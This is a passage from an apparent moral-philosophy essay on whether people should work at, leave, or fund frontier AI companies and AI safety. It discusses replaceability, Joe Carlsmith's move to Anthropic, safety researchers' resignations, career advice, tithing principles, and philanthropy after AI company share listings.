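80,000 Hours, which Todd helped to found, gives career advice to people who want to do good. In its early days it sometimes used replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway, as a partial defence of harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for presenting the idea too simply. Skilled posts often stay empty when the best candidate declines, and the second-best candidate may be much worse. People usually don't know how much of a job's effect would have happened anyway, and even if half of a great harm would have happened without the worker, the other half is still a great harm.

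The reasoning also goes wrong when many people use it at once. If all 5,000 employees work out that leaving would save 14,300 people each, the total is about 72 million. But if they all left together, the company could not replace them, and its 800 million expected deaths would be avoided unless a rival took over the work. The totals differ because the subtraction assumes that replacements never run out. Suppose 20,000 qualified people are willing to fill the 5,000 posts. The first 15,000 to refuse change nothing, and after that every refusal leaves a post empty. The effect of one refusal, like that of one marcher, therefore depends on how close the total is to the threshold.

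Some people take a harmful job for the money they can give away. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog quotes a man with more than three decades on Wall Street, who asks what everyone in the business of repackaging mortgages would have to donate to undo the harm they caused, and answers, "More than they have ever made." If a charity can save a life for $4,000, a company that ran a 10 percent risk of killing everyone would have to give $3.2 trillion to save as many people as it could expect to kill. That is more than Anthropic's reported target for its stock market listing, which was close to $2 trillion.

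Besides these practical objections, there is also a moral one, that an act can be wrong even if someone else would otherwise have done it. 80,000 Hours points out that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. MacAskill replies with another of Williams's cases, in which a captain is about to execute twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. The prisoners beg Jim to accept, and even Williams thought he probably should. MacAskill compares Jim to an altruistic engineer who takes a job at an oil company. If she causes no more pollution than her replacement would have and gives away much of her salary, nobody is worse off and some people are better off.

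This defence fits AI unusually well, because an extinction risk falls on everybody. If a careful person lowers the risk by taking a job that would otherwise go to a careless one, all 8 billion people gain, and none of them has an ex ante complaint against her, though they may all have one against the company. But the defence covers only people who lower the risk. It doesn't cover a talented model trainer who raises the risk by building dangerous systems faster than the next candidate would.

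MacAskill also gives two examples of people who worked for institutions they opposed. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than someone else would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. It would be strange to accuse either man of lacking integrity. But both used their positions against the aims of the people they worked for, whereas an employee who trains models as well as she can furthers her company's aims.

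MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George has a strong reason to refuse, but he thinks many other people's objections to a job rest on a mistake. His example is a climate campaigner who would hate to work for an oil company. If she objects only because oil companies damage the environment, and she could do more to limit climate change by taking the job and giving away much of her pay, integrity requires her to revise her attitude to the job. The same argument could apply to George if he opposes chemical weapons only because they kill people and taking the job would mean fewer deaths. Williams could answer that a man who will do anything a worse person would otherwise do has let the worse person decide how he lives. Both arguments have some force, and it matters how much George could achieve. His convictions are a sufficient reason to refuse if he would delay the research by a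 few days, but putting them first would be much harder to justify if he could keep a terrible weapon from ever working.

*If not me, then who?* (2024), a psychology paper, proposes a model in which people hold someone more responsible the harder it would have been to replace them. Even if people do assign blame this way, they may be wrong to, since an executioner is not innocent just because others would take his job.

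### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument Thorstad disputes, announced that he had left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and would help Anthropic specify the character and values of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in the disaster. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk. In his view, the only viable reason for a company to try to build it is that someone else may do so anyway.

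Carlsmith expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a leading AI company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share what it learns and give governments credible evidence of danger. He weighs this against the company's part in speeding up the AI race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he concedes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any argument that relies on the company making commercially crippling sacrifices.

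Carlsmith adds that a job can be worth taking even at an organisation that does harm overall. An employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is doing, so if it does harm, she probably will too, unless her own work does enough good to outweigh that harm. Writing rules for Claude might be such work. But he acknowledges the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their rules, in which case better rules would achieve little.

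Carlsmith says less about whether such a job is permissible than about whether it does good. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that certain safety researchers he knows at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, are acting rightly. This is the weakest part of his case, because people tend to think well of their friends and future colleagues. MacAskill's argument would support him better, since nobody could complain about work that lowered everyone's risk.

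Someone might also argue that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every company to follow, and stop. Carlsmith answers that some competitors would carry on whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic cannot treat its own choice as a choice for all of them. That is a reasonable defence of a company, but it works less well for safety researchers, who are a much smaller group with similar beliefs. If most of them refused to work for AI companies, the companies would lose expertise and much of their reputation for caution. Carlsmith admits that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent and that he is making this worse.

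He expects the job to put pressure on his judgement. His colleagues may influence him, and shares in the company would give him a reason to hope it succeeds. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares lost their value. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. These precautions help, although he could also have refused the shares, which would have removed one source of bias but left him with less money to give away or live on.

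His last worry is that outsiders will take his move as a sign that Anthropic can be trusted. He wrote the post partly to prevent this, and says in it that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with existing knowledge. But the post is long, and few of the people who learn that someone well known for worrying about AI risk has joined Anthropic will read it.

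Greg Colbourn, a reader, thought the post completely justified not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of contorting his reasoning to defend a decision he knew to be wrong. Richard Chappell answered that Carlsmith weighs the objections and replies differently than Colbourn does. Chappell is right that nothing in the post shows bad faith. Colbourn's better point is that Carlsmith could have had a large effect as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Judging replaceability means comparing an employee with the next candidate, but the employee also has to compare the job with the best other use of their time, and Carlsmith chose not to explain his thinking about that.

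Carlsmith says Anthropic may one day have to leave the race, and another reader, Michael Dickens, asked what conditions would make that right. Anyone who joins on similar grounds should be able to answer. A condition she writes down before she starts, such as the company hiding an accident or dropping a promised safety test, is harder to explain away once she has colleagues she likes and a large salary.

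### Why Coxon left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, aged 27, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be deciding alone to build such powerful systems. Nolan quotes his complaint that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), his main concern was AI that can improve itself automatically.

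Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This made his warning more credible. An act-consequentialist might still ask why he didn't wait two months and give the shares away. On the figures used above, if the researcher trained models for two months longer than she had to, she would cause about 670 more expected deaths. Donating a full year of her shares, worth $350,000, to a malaria charity would save about 87 people. If the risk is anywhere near 10 percent, waiting would therefore cause more expected deaths than the donation would prevent.

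Coxon's resignation drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). paddo reports that Amodei largely agreed with Coxon but planned for Anthropic to keep developing AI. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic, as a first step, to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same step. Some of this might have happened without Coxon, since the summer's break-ins and the July letter had already put the companies under pressure.

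Amodei and Coxon agree about most of the danger but disagree about whether the likely behaviour of rivals justifies continuing. That justification is the older chemist's argument applied to a whole company. A company that stops may leave the lead to a more reckless rival, but if every leading company reasons this way, none of them stops and their prisoner's dilemma continues.

Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from leading AI companies since 2023. This time, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him. They couldn't have done so if everyone who shared his fears had already left, but Hubinger might never have written his post if nobody had left. Coxon could have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, partly because their jobs differed. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his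 departure removed a skilled person from that work. Hubinger leads research on aligning models, which might suffer if he left.

Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic in February for a reason closer to George's. In *The world is in peril*, Müller (2026) describes Sharma as the company's head of AI safety and reports that he could not reconcile his work with his values. People who leave for this reason don't have to show that leaving will reduce the risk. But if their job was protecting others, they should consider who will do it next.

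### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) answers its title question with "it's complicated". It considers some jobs in safety research, security and policy among the best ways to reduce catastrophic AI risk. It recommends avoiding most others, including sales, fundraising and work on more powerful models, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. It considers it a weak excuse that someone else would otherwise do the job, because high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. Koehler (2024) announced a revision that August and explained that events of the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about such jobs.

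Some critics think this is still too permissive, and that no one should do anything to speed up AI until there is a plan for making it safe. Safety work can also speed up AI, by making models more useful. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces the risk on balance, but says that people disagree sharply about which research does.

Others think the advice is too strict. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more person would speed up the field by only one part in 6,000, since about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021. The adviser added that the newcomer might learn enough to do valuable safety work later. But a 6,000th of 800 million expected deaths is about 133,000. The plan could still be worthwhile if the later work were very valuable and the newcomer left the first job on time. 80,000 Hours is wary of such plans because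 people could use them to justify unethical acts.

80,000 Hours also discloses a connection to AI companies. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that organisation, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a reason to consult advisers with no such connection, though it does not show that the advice is biased, and much of the advice would be unwelcome to an AI company.

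Its most useful advice is that new employees should keep friends outside the company and avoid depending on its salary, so that they are able to leave. Chiodo told mathematics students that an employer may respond to an objection by threatening to fire them, which may be enough to silence someone with a mortgage and a family. The researcher can partly control how much such a threat would hurt her. If she spends most of her $700,000 a year, she will find it harder to refuse a dangerous order than if she lives on $150,000 and saves the rest. Someone who knows she may have to resign therefore has a duty to make sure she can afford to.

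A person who leaves can still have influence. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which is aimed at OpenAI staff, mentions Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models but, like many public bodies, can't match the companies' pay. The researcher could use her knowledge there without helping anyone win the race.

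### Whether outsiders must change career

The engineer does not work on AI, so he only has to decide whether to help. Moving into safety research would cost him $760,000 over ten years. If he kept his job and gave that sum to a charity that saves a life for every $4,000, he would save 190 people. In the university student's model, a safety career saves about 300 people now alive, after allowing for replaceability. On that estimate he does more good by moving, but if his research would save fewer than 190 people, he should stay and donate.

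He may also retrain for a year, fail to find a job, and go back to payment systems. He would then have lost $130,000 in pay, which could have saved about 32 people. With a 40 percent chance of a job, he would save 120 people in expectation by trying and about 95 by staying and donating what the attempt would have cost. The two options would save the same number in expectation if his chance were about 23 percent.

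Burnout can change the result too. MacAskill warns that people who take a job for altruistic reasons and hate it may become so miserable that they quit. If the engineer quit after two of the nine years he planned to spend in research, he might save about 67 people, assuming his contributions were spread evenly. He would also lose $270,000 in pay, which would have saved as many people if donated. A less ambitious job that he could do for all nine years would be better.

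These figures assume that he would donate the money. If he would spend it on himself, moving does more good even at low odds, but whether he must move then depends on how much his prerogative allows him to keep. A career also takes up most of a person's working life. Few people think anyone must marry whichever partner would enable them to do the most good, and some say the same about choosing a profession. The comparison is imperfect, because people love a husband or wife for who they are, while a job exists partly to serve others. But it helps explain why a demand to change career seems more intrusive than a tax that takes the same amount of money.

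Other people's interests also limit the demand. The engineer's partner would have to move, and he can't give up her job or friendships on her behalf. The nurse has two children to support and no relevant training, so going into AI research would put a heavy burden on her family for very little benefit. Morality can demand more of a young mathematician without dependants, particularly if, like Tsimerman, he has rare ability and doubts that his old work has a future. Talent strengthens the reason to change career because the same sacrifice would achieve more.

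A duty to consider changing career is much easier to justify than a duty to change it. The engineer could spend a few weekends on a small research project, show the result to someone in the field and apply for jobs before resigning from his own. With little time spent, he would learn whether his chance of being hired is nearer 5 percent or 50 percent. If he believes the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is at least a few percent and never tries to find out, he can't excuse himself by saying he would probably have been mediocre.

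### Verdicts for the engineer and the researcher

The table gives the answer under each moral view, assuming that the researcher's company imposes a large and avoidable risk.

| Moral view | The engineer | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| act-consequentialism | must move if he would save more people than his lost pay could | must stop training models unless her replacement would do more harm, then do whatever lowers the risk most |
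| agent-centred prerogative | must move if he would save hundreds of people, but may stay if he would save only one or two | must stop, because the prerogative does not cover harming others |
| Murphy's fair shares | may stay, since nobody is compensating him for the move, but must do his share in some other way | must stop, because the limit applies only to helping |
| contractualism | may stay, but should support a joint effort if one is possible | must stop, because everyone exposed to the risk can object |
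| Williams's integrity | may stay, unless AI safety has become one of his own deepest commitments | has a strong reason to leave if the work violates her commitments, even if someone worse replaces her |
| complicity | has no special duty, because he plays no part in the wrong | must stop, or show that her work does more to prevent the harm than to cause it |

The views disagree most about the engineer. Because so little is known about what he would achieve, it is hard to say that he acts wrongly by staying in payment systems, provided he has honestly looked into the alternative. That would change if his trial project went very well and a safety group offered him a job that it could not otherwise fill. He would then know that he could do a great deal of good, and the pay cut would be a weak excuse because he could still live comfortably on $110,000 a year.

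The researcher's position is much clearer, because most of the views imply that she should stop making models more capable. She doesn't have to leave immediately. She could first ask to move to a safety or security team, which might require little sacrifice, and decide in advance what would make her resign. If the company refuses to move her, she should resign, even though it will fill her post within a month.

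She would have a defence if she had good reason to believe, as Carlsmith does, that her company makes the world safer than it would otherwise be. But Carlsmith was defending work on how a model should behave, and making the next model more powerful requires a stronger defence. Before relying on such an argument, she should test it on informed people who have no stake in the company.

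## How much to give, and to what

People who stay in their present jobs can still pay others to work on AI risk. How much they have to give is a separate question from where the money has to go. The nurse might owe nothing, but if she chooses to give $6,000, she might still act wrongly by sending it to a charity that wastes it. Or she might owe $6,000 but be free to choose any decent cause.

### The case for 10 percent

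MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018), in *Giving isn't demanding*, looked for a principle so mild that the demandingness objection would have no force against it. They propose that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10 percent of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. By "middle-class" they mean the upper half of earners, and they exempt people with unusually high living costs, such as those with a disability that requires constant care. Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, examines their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

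1. Morality can demand a sacrifice that hardly lowers a person's well-being and does a great deal of good.
2. Giving away a tenth of their income would hardly lower the well-being of most people in the upper half.
3. The money would do a great deal of good, since about $4,500 given to the best public health charity saves a life.
4. So most of them ought to give at least a tenth.

The evidence for the second premise comes from comparing Americans whose incomes differ by a tenth. The poorer group is, on average, only about 0.1 points less happy on a ten-point scale. Aloyo replies that the comparison leaves out the experience of loss. Psychologists have found that losing money feels worse than gaining the same amount feels good, so a donor who resents giving may feel worse than someone who simply earns less. He expects this to make only a small difference.

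Mogensen, who is not a consequentialist, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he wouldn't be surprised if most philosophers who reject consequentialism thought a middle-class person must give a tenth to help the worst off. He was talking about poverty, and he thought the same philosophers were more likely to resist a duty to create additional happy lives.

The flat rate of a tenth of income is harder to defend than the general idea. Aloyo describes a secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year, which is less than a typical one-bedroom flat and a nursery place would cost him. He could live more cheaply, but few people would call giving away $4,000 a trivial sacrifice. A surgeon who takes home $300,000 could give $30,000 and hardly notice. A rule based on income also ignores wealth, so someone with $100 billion in an account that paid no interest would owe nothing. Because of past and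 present racism, Black Americans have far smaller savings on average than white Americans with the same income, which makes giving a tenth riskier for them.

Aloyo proposes that people give a larger share the richer they are. In his example, a surgeon gives nothing from her first $50,000 after tax, 10 percent of the next $25,000, 20 percent of the next $75,000 and a third of the rest. She gives $67,500 and keeps $232,500. He thinks the very rich should give away most of what they own. Defenders of a flat rate can answer that a simple rule is easier to remember and might raise more money. Aloyo knows of no evidence on this either way.

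### What the nurse and the early employee would owe

Suppose the nurse takes home $50,000 of her $60,000 salary, has $80,000 in savings and pension, and could keep her family housed and herself fit for work on $30,000 a year. The early employee has no salary, and almost all of his $50 million is gain on shares that pay no dividends. To calculate the fair shares, suppose again that a billion affluent adults fund a safety programme costing $50 billion a year, and that together they own $400 trillion.

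| Rule | The nurse | The early employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of income | $6,000 a year | nothing until he sells, then $5 million if he sells everything |
| Aloyo's rising scale | nothing | most of his fortune, perhaps $45 million |
| fair share of the programme, divided equally | $50 a year | $50 a year |
| fair share of the programme, in proportion to wealth | $10 a year | $6,250 a year |
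| Singer's strong principle | $20,000 a year | the whole $50 million, and then most of what he earns in a new job |

Under the flat rate, the nurse owes more than the man with $50 million, at least until he sells, and he can wait as long as he likes. Aloyo's scale fits their circumstances better, though a nurse without children could reasonably be expected to give something.

The fair shares are tiny because they cover only one cause and are calculated as if everyone pays. According to MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord, if half of all Americans followed the 10 percent rule, they would give an extra $612 billion a year. That is twelve times the programme's budget, so if everyone complied, AI safety would need far less than a tenth from anyone. Someone who gives a tenth to AI safety today is therefore already giving more than a fair share, to make up for people who don't give theirs.

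Singer's strong principle stops at $20,000 for the nurse only because giving more would leave her unable to work, and she would lose her income. Under his weak principle she would owe much less, but the early employee would still owe about $45 million, since he would lose nothing morally significant by living on the remaining $5 million. The theories that differ most on how much the nurse owes have nearly the same implication for the early employee, except for the two that ignore or cap what the rich can afford.

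A tenth may also be too low a limit for people with useful skills. *Increasing Demandingness in EA*, a blog post about effective altruism, says that a whole career can have about 300 times the impact of a tenth of someone's income, so a norm of "10% and you're doing your part" no longer fits. The figures used for the engineer give a ratio of only about seven. A tenth of his salary over ten years is $180,000, which would save 45 people through a malaria charity, while a safety career saves 300 in the university student's model. The career would still save many more people, but he would have to give up far more than a tenth to pursue it.

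### Free to give nothing, but not to waste a gift

Suppose two children are about to die. A bystander can save one or both of them, but either way he will lose his arms. The philosopher Joe Horton, who is not the Horton of the fair-shares debate, noticed that two natural judgments about this case lead to a strange result:

1. The bystander may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great.
2. It would be wrong to save only one child, because he could save the other without losing anything more.
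3. So if he is not going to save both, he ought to save neither.

The conclusion is hard to accept, since a child who could have lived would die. Horton called this the all or nothing problem. Theron Pummer's solution is that saving only one child is wrong but conditionally permissible. The bystander ought to save both or neither, but if he is not going to save both, he may still save one. Similarly, nobody should talk a donor out of supporting a mediocre charity if she would otherwise give nothing.

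Horton and Pummer (2017) apply this reasoning to charity in *Effective altruism for everyone*. They argue that anyone who is going to give ought to choose the charity that would do the most good with the gift, even if giving nothing would have been permissible. They support this with a principle called Costless Good, under which it is wrong to make a sacrifice for one good when the same sacrifice would achieve a greater good. They grant that this principle is controversial and offer a less controversial alternative, Costless Aid.

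Critics find it puzzling that the nurse may spend $6,000 on a holiday, which helps no stranger, but may not give it to a shelter for dogs. The best answer is that the sacrifice of giving up $6,000 justifies keeping the money but not choosing the worse charity, because she gives up the same amount either way. Being better than nothing is a weak defence in other cases too. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, compares the wasteful donor to an employer who pays sweatshop wages. The employer seems to act wrongly even if the workers are better off with the job than without it.

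However, the sacrifice is not always the same. If a hospice cared for the nurse's mother, the nurse would give up more than the $6,000 by sending it elsewhere, because she also cares about supporting the hospice. Sinclair's *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018) objects that the step from rescues to charity fails altogether. One reason to doubt that step is that a child in danger has a claim to rescue, while some of the good that charities do meets nobody's claim. If people who never exist have no claim to be born, a donor who buys bednets instead of helping to ensure that future people exist leaves no one's claim unmet.

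### Bednets compared with AI safety

In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, the philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer reports Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of how many lives $100 saves in different causes. By their figures, $100 spent on insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, saves 0.025 lives. The same amount saves about 300,000 lives if spent on deflecting asteroids, 200 million if spent on preparing for pandemics, and one trillion if spent on preventing an AI takeover.

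The last figure depends almost entirely on the number of future lives. If 10²⁴ are at stake, saving a trillion lives per $100 means that $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. For that same reduction in risk, the result varies greatly depending on whose lives are counted.

| Who counts | Lives saved by $100 of AI safety | Compared with $100 of bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ future lives | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
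| 10¹⁴ future lives | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| the 8 billion people now alive | 0.008 | about a third as many |

On these figures, a donor who counts only living people should buy bednets. But the effect of $100 on the risk is a guess, and the opposite could easily be true. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million living people. Saving that many with bednets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $320 billion, assuming that many nets could be used. AI safety is therefore the better buy for living people if $320 billion would lower the risk by more than one percentage point. The $50 billion programme would do better than bednets, at $625 a life, but the 100 million gifts of $6,000 would do worse, at $7,500 a life. Both examples are invented, and nobody has the evidence to say which is closer to the truth.

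Uncertainty about how many lives a gift would save limits the duty that Horton and Pummer defend. In a rescue, the bystander can count the children. Trials of bednets let a donor estimate the number, but no trial can measure how many people a grant for alignment research saves. If the nurse gives the estimate of $625 a life a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise expects the money to achieve nothing, the expected cost per life rises to $6,250, which is more than bednets cost. Another reasonable person might put that chance at one in two, and by her estimate AI safety would save a life for less than bednets do. Neither is like a man who saves one child when he could as easily save two, because neither knows which gift would save more people.

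The duty is much clearer when a donor chooses between groups doing similar work. If two groups test models for the same dangers and one does it twice as well for the same money, it would be wrong to choose the other because it has a nicer website. A donor who is unsure which cause is better can split her gift, although an act-consequentialist would object that a small donor should give everything to the cause that looks best.

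Hupfer herself objects that the comparison would harm the poor if everyone acted on it. Longtermists reply that none of their projects does serious harm in the near term. She answers that many decisions that are harmless individually can be harmful together. She compares them to a law that never mentions a minority but over ten years moves resources from that minority to a richer group. If longtermists treat such harm as absolutely forbidden, they must abandon their view. If very high stakes can justify it, the stakes will always be high enough, because they include tens of trillions of future lives.

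The objection is strong against anyone who takes the first row of the table literally, but as a prediction it has not come true so far. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, which funds both causes and is on course to spend about half of this year's money on AI safety, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026. Because Coefficient Giving's total funding has grown, its spending on AI safety has not reduced its aid to the poor, though it could if the total shrank.

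### Whether people who got rich from AI owe more

The early employee's fortune is no longer unusual. In November 2026 Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, though some have far more than others. OpenAI was also preparing a listing, but Nolan reported that it had slipped towards 2027.

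One argument that such people owe more than other rich people does not rely on beneficence at all:

1. Someone who profits by exposing others to an unjustified risk has no right to keep the profit while they still bear the risk.
2. The early employee profited by helping to build systems that expose everyone to such a risk.
3. So he ought to use the profit to reduce it.

A man who made his fortune from a factory that polluted a river should pay to clean the river before he gives to an opera house. Likewise, the early employee is less free than other donors to choose his cause. Donating malaria nets would do great good, but it would leave most of the people he helped to endanger no safer. Like other duties not to harm, this one isn't capped at a tenth of his income or limited by a prerogative to favor his own interests.

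Premise 2 is the weak point. If Carlsmith is right that Anthropic makes the world safer than it would otherwise be, its staff may have profited from reducing the risk. The argument is strongest against people who made models more capable while believing the risk was unjustified. Even for them, it does not justify continuing that work. If the early employee was responsible for 160,000 expected deaths, like each of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example, donating his $45 million would save at most 72,000 people, even at $625 a life.

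Some of the newly rich have made large promises. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven founders were pledging 80 percent of their wealth, with Amodei warning of a concentration of wealth that would "break society". That is a reason to give money away, but not especially to AI safety. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes where the promises stood a few days after the listing:

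| Source | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion | the company owns the fund and has announced no timetable for spending |
| shares pledged by staff | about $23 billion, at $95 a share | most cannot sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| the company's match for those pledges | about $53 billion, at $95 a share | three shares for each one from longer-serving staff, one for one from newer staff |
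| founders' pledge | $112 billion, at $83 a share | not legally binding; they may have to hold their shares until November 2027 |

At the listing price, the founders would still have an average of $4 billion each after fulfilling the pledge, more than the $3.7 billion Forbes estimated each was worth in January. The pledge is far more generous than giving a tenth, but by Aloyo's standard it could easily be higher.

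Little of this money is certain to reduce catastrophic risk. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic suggests its fund might make large donations to traditional charities, give money directly to particular groups or help workers whom AI harms. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying. The company does its safety research in-house, where the research also has commercial value. Canelakes reports that the company has separately given $40 million this year to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

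Donors who hold AI shares have a conflict of interest, because a rule that slowed AI companies down might make everyone safer but reduce the value of the donors' gifts. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the price of AI shares. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes the personal motive, but the nonprofit can still give more when the shares rise. The early employee could go further by selling his shares as soon as he can and letting people with no stake in the industry choose the grants.

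### Whether AI safety needs money or people

AI safety has much more money than it had two years ago. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its account of the change, forecasts a total of more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, more than in all of 2025. The grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million for an institute that Tsimerman is setting up to bring mathematicians into the field. Coefficient Giving approved the second grant 12 days after the first conversation about it.

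Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that wealth from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. This estimate covers all causes and assumes donors spend a tenth of the money each year.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It is recruiting, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but rapid growth makes the claim believable. For the engineer, this strengthens the case for applying, though a shortage of experienced staff doesn't mean anyone will hire a beginner. For the nurse, it means a large funder may already have paid for the most obvious projects. Her $6,000 is about six millionths of what Coefficient Giving alone will commit this year,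 but it could still be useful to a small group that wants to avoid depending on one funder.

Money can partly relieve the shortage of people, because donors can make up some of the pay that people like the engineer would lose by moving. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to pay more for the best candidates. But experience takes time to build at any salary, so someone who starts training now will not be a seasoned research manager next year.

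### Giving now or later

A patient donor can invest her money and give more later. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that this makes sense if the present is an ordinary period and more important ones lie ahead. If the present is uniquely important, he said, people should perhaps spend everything now. He was working on that question at the time but had made little progress.

For AI safety the choice is easier, because the money may soon lose its use. Suppose the nurse could earn 7 percent a year. Her $6,000 would grow to about $6,870 in two years. If there is a chance *p* that by then it will be too late for safety research to help, waiting does more good only if

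(1 − *p*) × 1.145 > 1,

which requires *p* to be below about 13 percent. Anyone who takes seriously the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will probably put it higher. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If tens of billions do arrive from the listings, a small gift will also matter less then than it does now.

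The one real advantage of waiting is that donors may learn what works. That is a good reason to keep some money back if the critical period turns out to be long, but not to leave it in a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants to charities. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so money given to one in 2027 may not reach a charity for years.

The people with the most to give may be unable to give it in time. Anthropic's founders may have to hold most of their shares until November 2027, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect the superhuman researcher to exist by then. The early employee may face a similar restriction. If its terms allow, he could still sign a binding promise now to hand over the shares when it ends. A safety group could rely on that promise to start hiring, perhaps with a loan, but it could hardly rely on a pledge he was free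 to withdraw.
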